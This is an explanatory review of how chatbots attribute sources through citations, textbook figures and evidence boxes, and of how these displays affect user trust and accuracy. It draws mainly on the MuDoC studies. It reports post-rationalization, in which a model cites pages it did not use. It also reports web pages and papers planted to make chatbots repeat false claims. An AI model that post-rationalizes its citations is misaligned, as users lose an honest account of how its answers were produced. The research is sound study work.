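# Document images, checkable sources and trust in AI chatbot answers, and how that trust relates to accuracy

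## What do trust, credibility and answer quality mean here?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary prose, and many now show where an answer comes from. Some put a numbered citation after a sentence. Others link to the supporting passage or copy a diagram from the source document into the reply. These are all forms of source attribution, which means showing the user which document or passage an answer, or a statement in it, is based on. Developers want source attribution to let people check answers and also to make people trust the answers more. These aims can conflict, because someone who already trusts an answer has less reason to check it.

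Researchers in computer science, psychology and communication have tested these features in experiments, but they use "trust" to mean different things, such as a rating on a slider or a click on a link. A finding about one often doesn't apply to another.

### One answer, three displays

Suppose a physics student asks a chatbot how fast two weights, one of 3 kg and one of 2 kg, accelerate when they hang from opposite ends of a string over a frictionless pulley. The chatbot answers that they accelerate at about 1.96 metres per second squared. The simplest display shows only that sentence. Another adds a small numeral 1 that links to a web page. The richest display puts the chat on the left of the screen and her textbook on the right. When she clicks the answer, the textbook scrolls to the page on pulleys and highlights the matching passage, next to its diagram, for a few seconds. *MuDoC* (Taneja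 and Goel, 2025) describes a working system with this split screen, and also uses pulleys as an example of a subject where a diagram helps more than a paragraph.

Accuracy means whether the answer is true, judged independently of the user. Here it can be checked with Newton's laws. The difference between the masses divided by their sum is one fifth, and one fifth of 9.8 is 1.96. All three displays use the same wording, so the answer is equally accurate in each, and any difference in the student's reactions comes from the display.

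Her trust is her belief that she can depend on the answer, or on the chatbot. Her reliance is what she does, for example writing 1.96 on her problem sheet. Lee and See make this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later researchers often cite for its definition of trust: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a student with ten minutes to the deadline may copy an answer she only half believes.

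The main rival definition, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* analyzes both definitions and combines them in a simple model, in which a person's willingness results from weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives. The same belief in the pulley answer might be enough for her to rely on it in a practice problem but not in an exam.

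Perceived credibility is how believable a person judges an answer or its source to be, whether or not it is true. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, explain that communication researchers treat credibility as the reader's perception rather than a property of the text, so two people can rate the same page differently. The judgement rests mostly on how trustworthy and expert the source seems. They list citations, clear writing and professional page design among the cues that can affect it. Credibility overlaps with trust, and a questionnaire item can often measure either, but a reader can find a textbook fully credible without needing to depend on it for anything.

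### Where the citation comes from

A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training, and it usually can't trace a statement back to a particular document. Retrieval-augmented generation first searches a collection, which may be one textbook or the whole web, for passages that match the question. It then gives those passages to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Basing an answer on specific documents is called grounding. MuDoC, for instance, retrieves up to five matching chunks of the textbook per search and instructs the model to answer only from the retrieved material. The software can then show the user those passages. Łajewska and Balog (2026) point out in *Trust Me on This* that without such a display, the user sees only the finished text, with no sign of whether the search missed something or the model made a mistake in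 writing the answer.

### Three parts of answer quality

Because the search, the writing and the documents can each go wrong, judging an answer means asking whether it is true, whether the cited page backs it up (citation support), and whether that page is reliable. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google has placed above its search results since 2024, include real answers that meet some of these standards but not others.

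In one Google search for when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. One of the three links under the answer led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs of a visit but no opening date. If the overview had correctly given 1986, that link still would not have supported it. Another link led to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a user who checked it could have become more confident in the wrong one.

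The usual test for citation support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A cited passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage doesn't mention his age, but the reader can work it out because the passage says he was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, so the test doesn't check whether the passage gives the right birth date.

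A citation attaches to a statement, which may be much smaller than the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example about the emperor penguin in which one citation belongs to the single word "tallest", and the reader has to reconstruct the full claim that no other penguin in the world is taller. This affects how researchers score answers. The AI company Oumi ran the tests of AI Overviews behind the New York Times article. According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, an overview counted as correct if it got the question right, and as fully supported only if the cited pages backed every claim in it. So an overview could be "correct" and still contain a false sentence about something the user hadn't asked.

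Linking to a reliable page doesn't guarantee a true answer either. When asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him as an inductee, but the overview above the link stated that there was no record of his induction.

A failure is harder to notice when the answer matches its source and the source is false. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain recounts that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. An answer that reported them faithfully would pass the "According to P" test, and a user who clicked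 through would find the claims on the page as cited.

Whether a source is reliable also depends on the question. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, describe two similar-looking answers to the same medical query, one citing a government health agency and the other a personal wellness blog. A blog may be fine for a cooking question. Seo and colleagues therefore score how well a source suits the subject separately from citation support, and found that AI models that did well on one often did poorly on the other. Neither score measures whether the answer is true. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) adds that a page can be useful for writing the answer and yet be out of date.

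Judging thousands of pages one by one takes a lot of work, so some researchers rate websites instead. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sites, and counts government websites and research publications as credible. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can miss false pages on sites that count as credible. In 2024 the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team posted two papers about an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", on a server for studies that have not been peer reviewed. Chatbots then described the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, even though one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". A rating by type of publication might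 well have counted both papers as credible research.

### How studies measure trust, and what each measure misses

The simplest method is a single rating. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people ask any question and rate each reply from 1 to 10. One number per answer makes it easy to compare displays, but a researcher can't tell from a 7 whether the person thought the answer was true, clearly written, or just close to what she expected. And because participants wrote their own questions, there was no ready answer key for the replies. Ding and colleagues also note that higher stated trust need not mean that people rely on the system more.

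A credibility scale with several items is more careful than a single question, though it still measures perception. People rate, say, how accurate, honest and expert an answer seems, and the researcher averages the ratings to reduce the effect of any one question's wording. The average can hide differences between the ratings, since a reader may think a source is both expert and biased. Participants may also rate different things if an item is loosely worded. Metzger and Flanagin note that someone rating Wikipedia might be judging the site, one entry, or the people who wrote it. Someone rating a chatbot might be judging the answer, the system or the cited page.

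Łajewska and Balog asked people to compare two responses, one drawing on relevant passages and the other on partly relevant passages or none. They asked "Which response do you trust more?", then repeated the question with an explanation of the sources added. Since the researchers know which response is better, they can see whether people pick it. The choice measures only relative trust, because someone may distrust both responses and still choose one. "Better" here also refers mainly to sourcing and coverage, and an answer that a model writes from memory can still be true.

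In a preference vote, people compare whole systems. In *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025), 30 graduate students solved one problem with a text-only chatbot and another with MuDoC, then said which they found more trustworthy and reliable. MuDoC differed from the other system in its pictures, clickable paragraphs and split screen, so we can't tell from the votes which of these influenced the students' choices, or whether they believed any particular answer.

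Reliance has to be measured through behaviour, most naturally by whether people adopt the answer as their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on how people use AI advice. Two common measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often a person's decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often a person changes their first decision after seeing it. Agreement doesn't always show reliance, because a student who had already worked out 1.96 can agree with the chatbot without relying on it. This is why 20 of the 22 papers used designs in which people answer alone, then see the advice, then get a chance to revise. The switch fraction doesn't distinguish a student who abandons a right answer for a wrong one from a student who does the opposite.

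The last common measure is whether people check citations, which is treated as a sign of less trust. Ding and colleagues base this on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. They recorded a check whenever a participant held the mouse over a citation, which revealed the web address. This definition is generous, because participants could see the address without reading the page. Not checking is also ambiguous, since a participant might trust the answer, be in a hurry, or not care much whether it is right.

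### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their review opens with two examples of overtrust. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. As an example of distrust, Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

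For chatbot answers, the corresponding behaviours are overreliance, accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance, rejecting a right one. In the pulley example, if the chatbot had left the lighter weight out of the total mass, it would have given 3.27, and it could have highlighted the same textbook page beside that answer. A student who copied 3.27 would be overrelying. She would be under-relying if she rejected the correct answer, 1.96, because she felt sure that a falling weight must accelerate at 9.8.

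A display might make students somewhat more willing to copy whatever the chatbot gives them. If the chatbot is nearly always right, this mostly keeps them from rejecting good answers, but if it is often wrong, the display mostly spreads errors. The average trust rating could rise by the same amount in both cases. The balance also depends on the stakes, since a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer about a pulley. A more useful display would raise trust in the correct answer, 1.96, and lower it in the wrong one, 3.27. This is discrimination, which is different from calibration, the match between how often people expect answers to be right and how often they are. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who simply go along with a highly accurate system will score well on their final answers without ever telling its good advice from its bad. To test whether they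 can, a study has to include some wrong answers and count separately what people do with them.

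## How does a chatbot place document pictures and checkable sources in its answers?

MuDoC, the split-screen system from the pulley example, is a useful case because its builders have described each step. Karan Taneja and Ashok Goel built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and other available software, without training a model of their own. They first tested it on a 357-page e-book about artificial intelligence. MuDoC answers in paragraphs with figures between them. Every figure is a grounded visual, a copy of a figure in the book. MuDoC does most of its work on the figures before anyone asks a question.

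### Preparing the textbook

The software first has to find the figures. In the process Taneja and Goel describe, a layout model examines an image of each page, draws a rectangle around each part, and labels it as a title, text, list, table or figure. Text-recognition software reads the words in every rectangle that isn't a figure. It can misread letters or lose formatting, so GPT-3.5 corrects the result. GPT-3.5 also summarises longer passages. The software stores the text in chunks of 2,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks share at least 500 characters, so a sentence that one chunk cuts off will usually appear whole in the next.

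GPT-4 writes a caption and a longer description for each figure so that a search can find it. The model uses the figure itself, the text of its page and the text of the pages on either side.

In the last step, the software turns all of these texts and figures into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text or picture is about, so items with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists a and b, the software calculates their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. MuDoC uses one embedding model trained to give questions and the passages that answer them similar embeddings, and another trained to do the same for pictures and the words that describe them. A question about two weights on a pulley should therefore have embeddings similar to those of the textbook's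 explanation and its diagram.

### Writing an answer with figures in it

When the student asks her question, GPT-4o can reply straight away or call one of two search tools, one for text and one for images. It writes the search phrase itself and can search more than once. For text, the software compares the phrase with the raw, corrected and summarised versions of each chunk, keeps each chunk's best score, and returns the top five chunks. For images, it averages the best score from each of the two embedding models and returns the top five. GPT-4o receives the images with their filenames, captions and descriptions. Its instructions are to use a figure only if it helps.

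GPT-4o writes an image tag, a short piece of web code containing the filename, where the figure should go. The software then replaces the tag with the stored picture and adds the caption that GPT-4 wrote earlier. *RAG-IGBench* (2025), a test of answers that mix text and images, uses numbered placeholders in the same way. In *M2IO-R1* (2025), a model reads the finished text answer and chooses which images to add and which sentence each one should follow.

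Placing figures in an answer is in some ways harder than retrieving them. Taneja and Goel found that GPT-4o often put the figures in a separate section with extra text, which made some replies extremely long.

### Why picture links are exact and text links are not

Every figure and most paragraphs in an answer are links to the textbook. The links look alike, but the software creates them in different ways.

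During preparation, the software saved each figure's page number, position and size. When a reader clicks on the pulley diagram, the software looks up those numbers and takes the reader to the exact place the diagram came from.

A paragraph has no such record, because GPT-4o paraphrases the book without recording which passage it used. Once the answer is finished, the software compares the embedding of each paragraph with the embeddings of text snippets in the book and links the paragraph to the closest snippet. It adds no link if the paragraph is shorter than 100 characters or the best match falls below a set threshold.

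Taneja and Goel noticed that some paragraphs linked to a short heading. A heading such as "Pulleys" probably matched a paragraph on pulleys because they share a subject, but it gives the reader nothing to check. *Lessons from a Multimodal and Trustworthy AI System for Intelligent Textbooks*, by Taneja, Singh and Goel, reports that some links in the MuDoC user study went to unrelated passages. One student complained that "it would instead send me to a non-relevant location in the text".

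A link to the right passage shows only that the passage and the paragraph are about the same topic. A paragraph with the wrong acceleration, 3.27, would probably get the same link as one with the right value, because changing one number barely alters its topic.

### What a picture from the document proves

One student in the user study said that MuDoC's images could not be hallucinated, meaning invented by the model, because the software had clipped them from the textbook. Taneja and colleagues make the same point. They are right about the picture itself, because GPT-4o only supplies a filename, and if it made one up, there would be no picture to insert. Taneja and Goel chose to use images from the textbook because, in early 2025, they considered image generators too unreliable for technical diagrams and graphs.

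A grounded visual is therefore certain to exist in the document, but it may not be relevant. Taneja and Goel found that some figures were only loosely connected to the topic. In the pulley example, the textbook might also have a diagram in which the 3 kg weight hangs over the edge of a table and pulls the 2 kg weight along a frictionless surface. Those weights accelerate at three fifths of 9.8, or 5.88 metres per second squared. If the search returned that diagram, the student would see a picture from her textbook next to an answer about a different arrangement.

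Students in the user study also saw figures with parts cut off, and sometimes two consecutive figures merged into one. The link still works in these cases, but it leads to a rectangle that the layout model drew incorrectly.

The caption needs its own check because GPT-4 wrote it, though a reader could easily assume it came from the book with the picture. GPT-4o can also misdescribe a figure in the surrounding text. Taneja and Goel investigated one such error and found that these errors were more common when GPT-4o received several images in one request. They suggest retrieving fewer images, though that would also give the model fewer to choose from.

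### Citations that the model writes itself

In the current version of MuDoC, GPT-4.1, which has replaced GPT-4o, cites passages as it writes its answer, instead of the software matching paragraphs to passages afterwards. *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) explains that every block of text in the book now has an ID, and each citation contains the document's name and the block's ID. The software turns the citation into a link icon and looks up the block's coordinates when someone clicks it. Text links now lead to an exact place, as picture links do, but the model can still choose the wrong block. Taneja and colleagues found these citations more reliable than the old matching, but they give no error rates for either.

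The search now returns up to ten text chunks and five images, and it combines embeddings with keyword matching. Keywords make up 25% of the score for text but 75% for images, perhaps because descriptions of figures consist largely of key terms. Georgia Tech has since added MuDoC to Jill Watson, its AI teaching assistant, and uses it in classes.

Model-written citations need no second step, but they depend on the model following the citation format in its instructions (*C²-Cite*, 2026). If the model writes the wrong ID, the link leads to the wrong block or to nothing.

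A less visible failure occurs when the model produces an answer from its training and then cites a document that seems to support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this post-rationalization. In its example, a model's answer gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites two pages, one that states the fact and another that only praises Berlin's nightlife. The nightlife page doesn't support the answer, and the model may never have used the other page to produce it.

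The researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each one into another page, and asked the question again. When the other page was chosen at random and the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered page 12% of the time. The figure was 57% for pages the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for pages it had cited for a different statement. Relevant pages might already have partly supported the statement, so the 12% for random pages is clearer evidence. The experiment covers only one model, from 2024.

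A page that supports a claim is useful to a student checking that claim, whether or not the model used the page. But because of post-rationalization, she can't treat the citation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Links found after the answer is written

Other systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that support it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on methods for supporting generated text with evidence, found that 18% of the approaches using outside documents worked this way, while 58% retrieved the documents before the model started writing.

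A search of this kind finds a page that agrees with the claim, but that page may have played no part in how the model produced the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* therefore describes such links as unfaithful by design. They can still help a reader check a true claim, but if the claim is a common mistake, the search may well find a page that repeats it. Some methods try to recover the real source by analysing signals inside the model, such as which parts of the input it weighted most, but this takes extra computation.

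*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citations written along with the answer to citations added later. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citations written along with the answer scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources. Citations added later scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the expected sources.

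This trade-off didn't appear on every dataset. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the more advanced method of adding citations afterwards did better on both measures, with 42% correctness against 21% and 75% coverage against 37%. On a set of scientific texts, the two approaches performed about equally. Saxena and colleagues found that good retrieval mattered more than timing. For citations written with the text, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%. Nearly all of the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

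### Links built from retrieved facts

Another approach collects the facts first and builds the answer from them, so that each sentence has a source from the start. In *GINGER*, Łajewska and Balog (2025) first have GPT-4 mark the parts of each retrieved passage that help answer the question, which they call information nuggets. The software groups nuggets about the same aspect of the question, ranks the groups by relevance, and has GPT-4 summarise each of the top groups in one sentence of about 35 words. A final step rewrites the sentences to read smoothly together.

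For the pulley question, one group might contain the formula for acceleration and another the assumption that the pulley has no friction. The sentence about friction would link to the passages in its group.

Łajewska and Balog write that the process guarantees grounding in specific facts, but a language model marks, summarises and rewrites the text, and it can make a mistake at any step. For example, a summary might drop the words "without friction" and turn a special case into a general rule, while still linking to the right passage. To test the rewriting step, they counted the important facts in the answers before and after it and found no significant difference. That is a good sign, but the count wouldn't reveal a new claim that the linked passages don't support.

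Links also can't show what an answer leaves out. In their 2026 study, Łajewska and Balog extended GINGER with a note that names what might be missing when an answer covers only one aspect of a topic. When the model had answered from memory, the display included a statement that the response had no traceable origin. MuDoC's original matching had no equivalent and could attach a link to any long enough paragraph that resembled something in the book, even one that GPT-4o had written from memory.

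### Boxes drawn on the page

The most visual form of source attribution shows an image of the source page with a box around the evidence. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which a model reads screenshots of documents, writes an answer, and gives the coordinates of the region that supports it. *Chain of Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to questions that need several searches, with boxes around the evidence in each document. Because the model works from screenshots, it can box a paragraph, a table cell or part of a diagram, and the software doesn't need a separate way of reading each file format.

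In these systems, the model has to find the evidence as well as the answer, and many models are much worse at finding the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. A response passed only if both the answer and the cited region were right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, passed on 76% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87 out of 100 for its answers alone, against Gemini's 86, but passed on only 59%. Qwen3.6-Plus also scored 86 for its answers but passed on 17.5%.

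Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1 to 5% of the failures, depending on the model, while citing the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 35 to 52%. The remaining failures were wrong answers. In one case, a model answered correctly but drew boxes around regions that were blank or incomplete. A user would probably notice a box around a blank region, but a box around the wrong table in a financial report looks the same as a correct one.

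People don't fully agree on where the boxes should go either. In *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), human experts marked the evidence for the same questions on the same pages. On average, the area two experts both marked was half the total area that either marked. They mostly agreed on the relevant content, but some drew tight boxes and others included the surroundings. A model's box can therefore differ from the reference box and still be useful. CiteVQA allows for this by also accepting a region if an AI judge finds that it supports the answer.

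De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, locate the evidence by covering up parts of the page. They give a model the page, the question and the answer, and measure how probable the model finds the words of the answer. Then they hide one element, such as a paragraph or table, and measure again. The score for an element Q is

Δ(Q) = log ρ(page without Q) − log ρ(full page),

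where ρ is perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the answer. If hiding the pulley formula cut the typical probability of each word from 0.8 to 0.4, perplexity would double and the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. Hiding the page number would change almost nothing, so its score would be close to 0. The element with the highest score counts as the source. This can fail when a page states the same fact twice, because hiding one copy leaves the other in view. De Grandis and colleagues therefore discard cases in which the top two elements score too close together.

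They used the method to label the evidence for about 296,000 questions, then asked sixteen models to draw a box around the evidence themselves. Even the largest models, with more than 30 billion parameters, rarely scored above 35% for finding the right element, and the smallest often scored below 10%. Training on the labelled examples improved the scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by more than 20 percentage points, and they overtook models about four times their size that had not been trained on those examples.

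## Do pictures taken from the source document make people trust the answer more?

The most direct evidence comes from the MuDoC user study, in which most students found the chatbot with pictures more trustworthy than a text-only one. Taneja and colleagues ran the study in person with 30 Georgia Tech graduate students. All had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, but none had taken the knowledge-based AI course that the textbook accompanies.

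Each session lasted 90 minutes. Students spent 7 minutes getting used to TexDoC, a text-only chatbot with the same language model and textbook as MuDoC, and then had 20 minutes to solve a problem on paper while asking it questions. They then had the same amounts of time with MuDoC and a different problem. One problem was about reasoning by analogy and the other about how a program can learn a concept from one example at a time. The researchers randomly chose which problem came first and told students not to ask either chatbot for the solution.

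MuDoC put between one and five figures from the book in 58% of its replies. Replies from both systems had about the same amount of text, around 1,750 characters.

### What the students preferred

After both problems, the students compared the two systems on a seven-point scale. For trustworthiness and reliability, 20 preferred MuDoC, 3 preferred TexDoC and 7 preferred neither. If the 23 students with a preference had picked at random, a split this uneven would happen about once in 2,000 studies. Students also preferred MuDoC for overall experience, by 22 to 4, and for engagement, by 26 to 3.

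Taneja and colleagues then had the students rate MuDoC's features separately. All 30 found answers with images useful, and 25 chose the top rating, "very useful". Having the document beside the chat was rated useful by 29 students, 18 of whom gave it the top rating. Of the 30 students, 29 found it useful to click an image to find it in the book, and 26 found it useful to click a paragraph.

A student can find a picture useful without trusting the answer more. One participant said that looking at MuDoC's diagrams helped them draw the diagrams that parts of the problems required. Others connected the pictures to trust, including the student who said that the pictures couldn't be hallucinated.

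Several students felt overwhelmed by replies with more than one image, and one said that MuDoC gave more images than necessary. Another said that "trustworthiness comes from concise and direct answers" and that MuDoC gave too much information. Extra figures can therefore lower trust, at least for readers who take a long answer as a sign that the chatbot failed to pick out what matters.

### Trust rose, but scores didn't

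Taneja and a teaching assistant for the course graded the solutions out of 12. Their statistical model allowed for differences between students and between the two problems. It estimated that students scored 0.350 points lower with MuDoC, with a standard error of 0.542 (p = 0.518). The 95% confidence interval is

−0.350 ± 1.96 × 0.542, or about −1.4 to +0.7.

The result is compatible with MuDoC lowering students' scores by more than a point, making no difference, or raising them by up to 0.7 points. For comparison, students scored 1.15 points lower on the harder problem. The study was too small to show that MuDoC had no effect on performance, although a gain of a full point looks unlikely.

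Taneja and colleagues suggest that some students had too much to take in, because they had to combine the text, the figures and the book under a time limit while using an unfamiliar system. MuDoC also took longer to start a reply, averaging 6.9 seconds compared with 4.1 for TexDoC.

Trust rose without a rise in scores, but the study can't show that the added trust was misplaced, because the researchers didn't compare students' reactions to right and wrong answers. If both chatbots were mostly right, the students who trusted MuDoC more may have been less suspicious of good answers.

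### Was it the pictures?

The 20 to 3 vote reflects all of MuDoC's features together. Besides the pictures, MuDoC had links, a split screen, and buttons that summarised a selected passage or explained it as if to a ten-year-old. TexDoC had no links to its sources, and its users had to open the book in a separate browser tab.

The students' explanations suggest that the links mattered more than the pictures. The top reason they gave for MuDoC's credibility was that they could go to the source of its text and images. One student took the links as proof that MuDoC wasn't making things up, but the software matched paragraphs to passages too loosely for the links to prove that. The explanations don't establish which feature raised trust, though. Every picture was also a link, so a student who praised navigation may have been thinking of the pictures too, and people don't always know what influenced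 them.

Another problem is that every student used TexDoC first. In pilot sessions, students who started with MuDoC then tried to make TexDoC imitate it, for example by asking for explanations suitable for a ten-year-old. Keeping TexDoC first avoided this, but it meant that students had already spent 27 minutes practising with a chatbot and the same book when they began using MuDoC, and that MuDoC was fresher in their minds when they filled in the survey. The order could also have affected the scores, through practice or tiredness.

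Comparing two systems directly also draws attention to their differences. A student who has just used a plain chat window will notice the pictures and may guess which system the researchers built. The researchers also asked students to try all of MuDoC's features during its warm-up.

The participants knew AI unusually well. Six described themselves as AI researchers, 12 as developers and 12 as users. People who know that language models produce made-up information may care more about seeing a source, but they may also be less impressed by a diagram, so it isn't clear whether the effect would be larger or smaller in the general public.

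The preference was also less certain among the 15 students who used MuDoC for the harder problem. On average they leaned towards it on trustworthiness, but not significantly (p = 0.076), which could easily happen with so few people even if the preference was real. Students who used MuDoC for the easier problem rated it significantly higher on engagement, memorability and confidence than those who used it for the harder one. Taneja and colleagues don't list trust among these differences, but how well the work went seems to have affected students' opinions of the software.

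### A trial that isolated the pictures but not trust

Taneja and colleagues fixed several of these problems in their 2026 trial. They recruited 124 biology majors online and randomly assigned each to one of three systems for learning about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. One group used the newer version of MuDoC. Another used TexDoC, which now had the same clickable citations, so the two chatbots differed only in the images and the instructions for using them. The third group used a search tool that highlighted passages and figures in the textbook.

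After 15 to 25 minutes of study, the MuDoC group averaged 7.24 out of 10 on a test and the TexDoC group 6.55, a significant difference (p = 0.010). The search group averaged 6.77. Seven of the ten questions involved visuals, which probably favoured people who had just seen the diagrams. The result is still good evidence that textbook figures can help people learn a visual subject, a benefit the 2025 study had not found.

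None of the seven survey questions in the 2026 trial asked about trust. The closest ones asked whether the responses were helpful, detailed and clear, and the two chatbots' ratings on these did not differ significantly. In the 2025 study, by contrast, every student called the images useful. The results may differ because people in the 2026 trial saw only one system, so those without pictures could not compare it with one that had them. If so, part of the trust preference in the 2025 study may also have come from the comparison.

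The MuDoC group clicked on citations somewhat less often than the TexDoC group, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Perhaps the pictures made people feel less need to check. A simpler explanation is that MuDoC users already had the diagrams in front of them, while TexDoC users complained of switching between tabs to find them.

The pictures may also have drawn attention away from the links. When the researchers asked what was best about the system, 14 people in the TexDoC group mentioned its transparency, including the links back to the textbook. People in the MuDoC group had the same links but mostly praised the visuals and simplified explanations.

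### Photographs that prove nothing

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question by putting photographs next to short claims. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students in New Zealand and Canada the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph. They asked some students to judge the claim "This famous person is alive" and others to judge "This famous person is dead", in both cases within three seconds.

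One photograph showed John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with microphones and a flag. You could tell from it that he was some kind of politician, but not whether he was still alive. Even so, the photographs made students more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. The effect appeared mainly for names the students didn't know well.

In a further experiment using trivia, the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches seemed truer next to a photograph of macadamia nuts, even though the photograph gave no evidence of their evolution. Here the effect appeared mainly for difficult claims, which people had answered correctly only 40 to 60% of the time in earlier testing.

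Newman and colleagues think that a picture shown with a claim makes it easier to call up related thoughts and images, which people mistake for evidence. To test whether people simply regard photographs as trustworthy, they replaced some photographs with short descriptions, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting photographs in particular.

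To measure the effect, the researchers used a number called response bias, which shows how far a person leans towards answering "true". If H is the share of true claims that she calls true and F is the share of false claims that she calls true, then

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A negative c means that she leans towards "true". A companion measure, d′ = z(H) − z(F), shows how well she separates true claims from false ones, which is a form of discrimination.

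Suppose she accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones without photographs, and 70% and 50% with them. Her c falls from 0 to about −0.26, but her d′ stays at about 0.5. The photographs have made her more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A figure in a chatbot's answer could have the same effect, and an average trust rating wouldn't reveal the problem.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* notes that other researchers have replicated the photograph effect several times, and *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that it can last beyond the first few seconds. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues compared related photographs, unrelated photographs and no photographs. Related photographs raised belief when the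 same person also saw claims without them, but not when each person saw only one type of display.

This matters for MuDoC because its students also used both systems, and only some of its replies had figures. The comparison is limited, though, because the students in the photograph experiments made quick guesses about single sentences, while MuDoC's users had 20 minutes, a textbook and a reason to get the answer right. Many textbook figures also contain information about the question, unlike a photograph of a bowl of nuts.

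### Brain scans and graphs

A widely cited 2008 study reported that readers agreed more with a news article about brain research when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on that finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people in total.

Participants read a BBC article titled "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image, and rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The original study found a difference of 0.26 points. When Michael and colleagues combined its data with their own, the difference shrank to 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). A brain image therefore has little or no effect on agreement with this article.

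In a separate set of experiments, irrelevant neuroscience language did make bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Michael and colleagues speculate that a brain scan means little to people who can't connect it to anything they know, so it doesn't bring related thoughts to mind as a photograph of a politician does. If they are right, a technical diagram might do little to increase a beginner's trust but more to increase that of a student who partly understands the subject.

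The evidence on graphs has followed a similar course. Tal and Waksink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that adding a trivial chart to a text about a drug made people believe more strongly that the drug worked, which they attributed to people associating charts with science. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with 623 people and found that the text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand slightly better how effective the drug was.

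There is only weak evidence for the idea that any scientific-looking picture makes people believe a text. The photograph effect has held up better, but mainly when people don't know the answer and see some claims with pictures and others without.

### Recent experiments with AI systems

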